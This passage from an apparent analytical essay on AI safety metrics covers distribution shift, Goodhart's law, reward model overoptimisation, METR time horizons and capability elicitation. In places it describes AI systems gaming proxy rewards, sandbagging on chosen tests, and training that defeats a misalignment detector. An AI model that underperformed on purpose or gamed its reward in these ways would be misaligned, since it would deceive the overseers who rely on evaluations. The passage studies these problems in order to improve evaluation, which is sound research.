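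Russell concluded that the chicken needed a subtler idea of how far the future repeats the past. An account of why farmers keep chickens would have supplied one. But a chicken could also have known what to expect by seeing what happened to last year's flock, even if it understood nothing about farming. The record of Russell's chicken could not have included a bad outcome before the one that killed it, so the useful evidence was in other chickens' records.

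### What data without outcomes cannot show

Companies collect large amounts of data about new models before they know what harm, if any, the models will do. In machine learning, such data are called *unlabelled* because they lack the true answer, or *label*, for each case. One might hope that a clever enough analysis of unlabelled data would reveal a change in the relation between the metric and harm.

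Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this hope fails without further assumptions. They considered a learner that has labelled cases from the old conditions and unlabelled cases from the new ones, and has to predict the missing labels. People had proposed three assumptions that might make this possible:

- The inputs in the old and new conditions have similar distributions.
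- A single rule, of the type the learner considers, works well in both.
- Each input has the same probability of each label in both, as in covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared rule are together enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if either is missing, assuming covariate shift does not make up for it.

In one of their constructions, points lie close together along a line. Every old case falls on an odd-numbered point and has the label 0, and every new case falls on an even-numbered point. The points are so close that the old and new inputs look almost identical to a learner that can only divide the line at one place. In one possible world, all the new cases also have the label 0, and in another they all have the label 1. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. Its error rates in the two worlds add up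 to 1, and in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. A larger sample or a better algorithm would not change this. The company with the new training method is in the same situation, since it would see the same scores whether the method added 2 to the danger or nothing.

Attempts to correct for a shift can also backfire. A common method gives extra weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same labelled old data and the same unlabelled new data, where reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one task and raises it from nothing to almost 100% in the other. Later researchers tried to find a representation of the data in which old and new cases look alike and the old error is small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample to this approach too, in *On Learning Invariant Representation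 for Domain Adaptation*.

These are worst cases, and unlabelled data often help. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that such data help in some settings, although the amount needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. Researchers can estimate accuracy by checking how often separately trained models agree on new cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked models almost correctly on two collections of unfamiliar images, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926.

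Agreement between models is misleading when they share a shortcut, because they can then agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when the data contained no misleading shortcuts, but overstated accuracy when it did. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are weak because they rely on evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased when conditions change. It proposes using a second, broadly trained model as a guide. That should help if the second model does not use the same shortcut, which evaluators would again have to establish.

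Labels from other datasets are a poor substitute for labels from the new conditions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared ways to detect when probes of a model's activations agree on a wrong answer. For one type of probe, a detector trained on labelled cases from the new conditions had an AUROC of 0.824, one that needed no labels had 0.705, and one trained on labels from other datasets had 0.641. For the other type, the label-free method did best, with 0.773, and the detector trained on labels from other datasets again did worse, with 0.657. A company that tests a new model with a detector validated on older systems is relying on labels from other conditions in much the same way.

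### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same score can behave very differently once conditions change. Training data usually allow many solutions that do equally well on a test drawn from the same source. Some rely on features that will still be informative elsewhere, and others on features that happen to work only on data from that source. The score does not show which kind of solution training has found. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard name, *underspecification*.

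In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect breast cancer in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Models that were right 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so it was not just luck in individual runs. Measuring accuracy more precisely at the familiar hospitals would not have shown which models would fail at the new one.

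*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring how underspecified a task is by counting the distinct solutions researchers can train for it. If there are many, a good score deserves less trust. This method is practical for small classifiers but much less so for frontier language models, because each training run is so expensive that developers will not repeat it many times to compare the results.

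A metric's readings can look normal even when the model will fail on new data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) trained a small language model to tell fake news articles from genuine ones and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of relevant articles a classifier finds with the share of its selections that are right. The model scored 0.9999 on articles set aside to check its training but averaged 0.26 on topics it had not seen before. It had learned to recognise where the articles came from instead of anything about their truth. A simpler model's score fell less when this clue stopped working.

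Poor calibration was part of the failure. The language model still ranked articles on the new topics fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.95, and the best possible cut-off would have raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.80. The worked example is similar, in that the ranking holds up but the cut-off no longer works. But choosing the right cut-off requires labels from the new topics, and until those are available, the near-perfect validation score is the only score there is.

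### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues had a more hopeful main result, which seemed to offer a way round these problems. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way, such as satellite images from later years or animals photographed in new places. Accuracy under the new conditions was often different, but predictably so:

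Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. This line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on a remake of ImageNet, a standard image test, and for 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. In the cases examined, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

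This pattern, *accuracy on the line*, was a correlation that nobody could fully explain. If it held everywhere, evaluators could use it to rank models for conditions in which nobody had tested them. But Miller and colleagues reported exceptions, including the cancer samples, and offered only a simplified theory as a starting point. In the wildlife photographs, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife. Because of this difference in training, a line fitted to one group would have given wrong predictions for the other.

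The relation can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to the cancer samples in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID and OOD mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or like and unlike the training data). They took ten networks, retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, and tested each version after each of ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a method that pushed them to rely on different features. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets.

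Teney and colleagues then showed how earlier researchers could have missed the inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney's team kept only the ordinary models that had completed all ten passes and put all the networks on one graph. A correlation between a metric and its target may likewise depend on which models someone includes, and the models that companies publish are not a random sample of those they could have trained.

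Experiments that changed the training data have explained some of the reversals. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the geographic region gave a misleading clue to the answer. When they also corrupted many of the training labels, and the models memorised the errors, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker with corrupted labels when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors. In a simpler mathematical setting with corrupted labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data. This partial mechanism is useful because it gives an evaluator specific things to check, such as label errors and memorisation, before using accuracy on familiar data to predict accuracy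 on new data.

A positive overall correlation can also hide a negative one in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from another hospital system. The models' accuracy on the original data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 new images. But on 55,000 (77%) of the new images, the correlation was −0.60, so the strong overall correlation must have come mainly from the remaining 23%. For photographs of wild animals, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images.

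Salaudeen and colleagues searched for these subsets, and a long enough search will find a negative correlation somewhere. To guard against this, they chose the images using one group of models and checked the result on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The X-ray result was also medically meaningful, since models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But the subsets vary greatly in size, and in one collection of drawings the largest was only 6% of the images. Their published abstract accordingly claims only that the overall pattern "can be" an artifact of pooling.

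Researchers have confirmed the line many times, but this may be because they mostly tested it under shifts too mild to break it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a misleading shortcut, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Its audit found that most leading datasets still display the line, which suggests that they do not contain the shifts they were meant to test. The paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a misleading association.

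Success under one change is also weak evidence about another if both results only reflect a model's general quality. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checks for this by predicting a model's accuracy on each changed test from its accuracy on familiar data, then correlating the prediction errors between tests. An evaluator who skips this step may find that good models do well on both tests and mistake that for evidence that they handle changes well.

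Measuring how much the data has changed may be more informative than measuring the model. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied models trained on data from several sources, and varied how the labels were distributed among the sources. It measured accuracy on the group that each model handled worst. Across five training runs, this accuracy before the change did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy afterwards, but the size of the change predicted the later accuracy well. Five runs are few, and the researchers set the size of the change themselves. A company that releases a model rarely knows the size of the change, though it could estimate part of it by comparing its test prompts with what users send.

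## Selecting or training models on the metric

A company can cause a regime shift through how it uses a metric. Recording a safety score has no effect on the company's models, but if it releases whichever model scores best, or trains models to score higher, it ends up with different models, and the old correlation may not hold for them. Economists described this problem in the 1970s.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

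In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed the money supply. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". His 1975 law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities, which depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

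Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a related argument in 1976. Economists estimate their models from people's past decisions, and people made those decisions in light of the policies of the time. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". One of his examples was the trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers produce more when their own price rises, because they cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising. In simplified form:

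output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. An economist with data from such a period would see a stable trade-off and might advise the government to keep inflation at 4%. People would then come to expect 4%, and the extra output would disappear.

Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but denied that this was evidence about the effects of a new policy. A safety metric's record under one set of rules is similarly weak evidence about what developers will do under another. For example, a legal limit on pretraining loss would favour ways of gaining capability that leave the loss unchanged.

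### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a metric can separate it from the goal:

- *Regressional*: high scorers tend to have had lucky errors as well as high value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which is an imperfect guide to how well they play.
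- *Extremal*: optimisation reaches values at which the relation is different. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes in a way that changes the metric without the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks has taught them nothing.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the metric with aims of their own. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

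The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths are an example of causal failure. Ordinary checks can miss extremal failures. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a simple model accurately predicts the results of randomly assigned treatments, even on fresh data, but the treatment it rates best lies at the edge of the range and achieves nothing. More data of the same kind would not help, because treatments near that edge make up only a small part of any random sample.

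### How much of a high score is error

The regressional case has an exact solution. Suppose that U, a model's score on a safety test, is the sum of its true safety V and an error N, with higher numbers meaning safer:

U = V + N

V and N are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_V and σ_N. If a model scores u, a true value of v requires an error of u − v. The probability of v is therefore proportional to

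exp(−v²/2σ_V²) × exp(−(u − v)²/2σ_N²)

As a function of v, this is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak the derivative is zero, which gives

v/σ_V² = (u − v)/σ_N²

and therefore

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_N²)

A model's expected true value, V, equals its score, U, multiplied by the square of the correlation between U and V. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected true value is 81% of the score, and with 0.5 it is 25%.

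If both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.71 and the expected true value is half the score. A company that picks the highest scorer from a group of such models can expect the following:

| Models to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If the company needs a true value of at least 2, a model that scores 3.55 is still more likely than not to fall short. Choosing the highest-scoring model from a larger group gives a safer model on average, but its score also overstates its safety by more.

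### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They proved that if the error is independent of the value, has a tail that is heavy in a slightly stricter sense, and the value's own tail is sufficiently lighter, then

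E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

If the threshold is high enough, the models that pass are on average no better than models picked at random. An extreme score requires either an extreme true value or an extreme error, and the error is much more likely.

The difference can be invisible at moderate scores. The table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed one (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), both with a standard deviation of 1, as the true value also has:

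| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a model that scores 5 is probably worse than one that scores 3. A test scored from 0 to 100% can't have heavy-tailed error in the strict sense, but a rare fault that gives a bad model 100% causes a similar problem.

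Kwa and colleagues also examined two open *reward models*, networks that learn from people's judgements to score a language model's answers. They used them to score tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring because they prove that light-tailed errors are harmless when error and value are independent, but they think that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a strong case in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the value is smallest, so raising the metric drives the value towards its minimum.

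### Reporting a score

When people only report a metric and don't use its questions to choose or train anything, a model's score is neither too high nor too low on average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this on models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on 16 questions. The gain on those 16 questions typically differed from the real gain by 15.5 points. Comparing the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the process had never used removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points, which was still about as large as a typical gain.

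Scores on a public leaderboard are usually subject to selection, because readers look at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that each model's score is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest score biases it upward. To estimate this bias on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and 173 models on its leaderboard, they repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. The resulting correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point difference is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

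### Choosing among finished models

Xu and colleagues tested their correction by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half, using one half to rank the models and the other to score them again. On average, the winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points before the correction and by 0.73 after it. The exaggeration in the winner's score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. These benchmarks measure ability, but a developer that picks the model version with the fewest harmful answers will underestimate that version's harm rate for the same reason.

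A developer can also choose among models before anyone else sees their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. A reader who saw only that score could not correct for this bias.

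Selecting repeatedly on the same questions is worse. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang ran the rewriting process on three tasks with two sizes of model, and compared the final score on the selection questions with accuracy on 600 others. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, the measured gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. That comparison used only four runs per task.

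More questions do not help if the metric rewards the wrong thing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised the model's score for explaining its answers from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Training on the metric

Training applies more pressure than choosing, because it can produce behaviour that none of the original candidates had. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Only one in ten ideas for training yields an aligned model. If a company tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, then

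P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the company trains on the test instead, and training can easily change the result without changing what the test should detect, the probability stays near 10%. The 50% depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. If none of them works, a company that keeps trying until a model passes will end up with a misaligned one. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that normal training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, so developers have to decide which to train on and which to reserve for measurement. In general, training on a monitoring signal makes it less informative about the behaviour it should reveal.

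In their classic experiments on reward models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They then optimised answers against proxies, which were imperfect copies of the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy scores kept rising. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy.

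Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a reward model can bear. They measure pressure by the KL divergence, which compares the new distribution of answers, P, with the original one, Q:

K = Σ P ln(P/Q)

In their theoretical model, the true gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further pressure cannot raise this limit and risks making the answers worse.

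A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The reward models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With error-free comparisons, the highest true gain grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this explained 97% to 99% of its variation. The growth is slow, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. The experiment chose among existing answers without retraining the model that wrote them, so it is indirect evidence about training.

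*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward stayed near zero, averaging 0.03 in the second half of training, when the proxy averaged 1.02. The designers chose a crude proxy on purpose, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found similar failures with more plausible proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in a language model. In the traffic simulation, average speed was the proxy for short commutes. Each proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary starting policy. Training on the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than at the start.

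Developers usually try to prevent this by penalising the KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that one answer in a million has an error of +1,000. If training makes such answers a thousand times as common, the average reward rises by about 1 but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising a different quantity, the chi-squared divergence:

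χ² = Σ (P − Q)²/Q

For the same change it is about 1, so the penalty is far harder to avoid. The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions, and it provably guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. The guarantee requires less penalty when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward at the start. In the reported experiments, this kind of penalty improved true performance in every setting.

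Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human judgements as the language model changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

### When the target keeps improving

A metric can still rank outputs correctly under heavy optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest example, a metric that equals the target plus a constant. Because this metric ranks every possible output correctly, choosing by it can never make the target worse on average, however strong the optimisation. But a constant error still makes a fixed cut-off misleading, as in the earlier example of a training method that added danger without changing the score.

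An imperfect ranking can also remain useful for selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law *benign* when the correlation fades among the highest scorers but the target continues to rise. This happens in the normal case above. With equal standard deviations, the correlation is 0.71 across all models but only 0.32 among those whose scores are more than two standard deviations above average. An evaluator who looked only at the top models might conclude that the metric no longer worked, even though a stricter threshold would still select better models.

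Some experiments also showed real gains. In Hu and Tang's study, the smaller model's true accuracy at classifying questions rose by 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and by 24.2 with 256, although the scores exaggerated the improvement. On grade-school mathematics, no version of the process gained more than 3.1 points, probably because there were fewer good candidates to find. Selection can't improve the target if hardly any candidate is better than the current one.

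In the cases where the target kept improving, the optimiser could not reach any candidate whose score was raised much by the metric's error alone. Whether it can reach one depends on the optimiser as well as the metric, so the same reward model can be safe for choosing among ten answers and misleading for a long training run. Developers can look for the limit by measuring the target directly at several levels of optimisation pressure and stopping where it peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could locate the peak because they had the gold score. A company that cannot measure its target cannot locate the peak from the metric, because the metric rises both before and after it.

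## Capability evaluations

Companies use capability evaluations mostly to argue that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. The best-known measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in March 2025. It expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time, which people without technical training can understand. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of rising horizons helped build support for slowing AI development.

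### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set, which contains 228 tasks in 79 families. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's *human time*, t.
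2. If too few people succeed, or METR cannot obtain a measurement, an expert's figure takes its place. This was necessary for 29% of the tasks.
3. Each AI system attempts each task several times without help. METR records only whether it succeeds, and ignores how long it takes.
4. METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

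At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β). GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. METR gives large families of similar tasks less weight because results within a family are correlated.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and they can be very different. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.6:

| Success rate | Human time of the tasks |
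|---|---|
| 99% | 3.6 minutes |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 5% | 360 hours |

Nobody should therefore expect this system to do a 12-hour job reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, all very short. A rule-out claim may depend on the low-success end of the curve, since an attacker who can try many times may accept a 5% success rate. But the curve averages over tasks, so a 5% rate could mean that the system succeeds at every task once in 20 attempts, or that it always succeeds at one task in 20 and never at the others. Repeated attempts help only in the first case.

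### What the horizon predicts

Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. METR's curves do not use release dates, so this trend is not built into the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

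The trend is steadier than the levels because an error that multiplies every human time by the same number scales all the horizons equally and doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR recruited stronger engineers for harder tasks, its human times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

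Doublings can also differ in difficulty even when the doubling time is stable. Nguyen and Fithian modeled a task's difficulty for AI as a more flexible function of how long it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

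The trend has a mixed record as a forecasting tool. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon should have reached only about 6.4 hours in the two and a half months between the two models. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was consistent with both the old trend and a sudden jump well above it.

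### What it omits

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and goals that a program cannot score. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

Time horizons based on METR's chart may be far longer than those for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general capability index, and employees may have given the models some impossible tasks. Still, errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could hardly produce such a large gap on their own.

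A metric that overstates a model's practical ability is a conservative basis for arguing that the model is not dangerous. But the gap between measured and practical ability may close. If developers find a way to train models on messy work, practical ability could increase many times over while scores on clean tasks barely change. A company used to discounting high horizons would then discount them too much.

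### Why measurement is getting harder

METR addressed these problems in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, gives a doubling time of four months. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

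Measuring how long people take on longer tasks requires many hours of skilled work. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they need a total of 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon could pass 32 hours before anyone had finished preparing the tasks. Evaluators can save time by estimating how long people would take, but then part of the scale is based on guesses, mainly for the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the strongest models.

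Open-ended tasks are hard to score. In one METR task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This suggests that models' research judgement lags behind their coding, though two tasks can't show by how much.

Training methods may explain the lag. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and the original time horizon used only tasks of that kind. Developers have therefore been training models on the same kind of work that the metric measures. Even if nobody trains on METR's own tasks, this training can raise the time horizon faster than it improves models' ability to choose a promising research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did worse on the open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's use of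 them.

### Unable, or badly tested

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out, which evaluators call poor *elicitation*. In the second case, an attacker with more time or better tools may succeed with the same model.

Testers can check for several causes of poor elicitation:

| Possible cause of failure | How testers can check |
|---|---|
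| The model refuses | Test a version without refusal training |
| The prompt or tools are unsuitable | Try other prompts, tools and scaffolds |
| The model had too few attempts or too little computing time | Increase both and see whether the score rises |
| The model is holding back | Train it briefly on correct solutions and see whether the score jumps |

The result of a capability evaluation depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about 90% of the time, but will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. If the score is still rising when the testers run out of money, they have found only a lower bound on the model's ability.

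Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to exclude. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites experiments in which van der Weij and colleagues induced models to do badly on chosen tests without losing their general abilities. A large jump in a model's score after brief training suggests that it already had the ability, because learning a difficult skill from scratch usually takes more training. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the testers may have trained it badly.

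Capability evaluations can show that a model has an ability, but they can't rule out that an untried method would reveal one they missed. How well they support a claim that a model lacks an ability depends on whether the same methods have found hidden abilities in models known to have them. Kaur recommends using positive controls to test this.

### Saturated tests

A test is *saturated* when the strongest models pass nearly all of it. It can still give a lower bound on their ability, but no useful upper bound. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, there are ten of them, and a model solves them all. With β at 0.6 as before, and treating the tasks as independent, its chances of doing so would be:

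| True 50% horizon | Chance of solving one 16-hour task | Chance of solving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.1% |
| 64 hours | 77% | 7% |
| 256 hours | 92% | 42% |
| 1,024 hours | 97% | 76% |

A perfect result rules out horizons below about 54 hours by the usual 95% standard, but it is not evidence against any longer horizon. Repeating the same ten tasks would not help, because the evaluator needs tasks that the model fails.

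The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide because the tasks behind METR's original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and the enlarged suite was already close to saturation (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). METR now treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and it could not set an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5.

Evaluators often turn to judgement when a test can no longer put an upper limit on what a model can do. When Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for research ability, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of a junior remote colleague, and they said it could not. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no test covers. But Anthropic changed its method just when the tests stopped being reassuring, nobody had a record of how often such surveys are right, and its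 employees had an interest in the answer.

### A test against outcomes

Evaluators can rarely compare test scores with what people achieve in the real world. One exception is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In a real laboratory, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the main skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the main outcome was how many people completed a core set of the tasks.

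Benchmark results had suggested that AI help might make a large difference. OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

The trial found no significant difference:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
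| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

These percentages represent four people with AI and five without who completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI help cutting completions by three quarters or nearly tripling them. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also probably got further through the intermediate steps.

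The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is poor evidence that they gave no help, because it did not rule out a doubling of the success rate, which would matter to someone worried about one determined attacker in a thousand.

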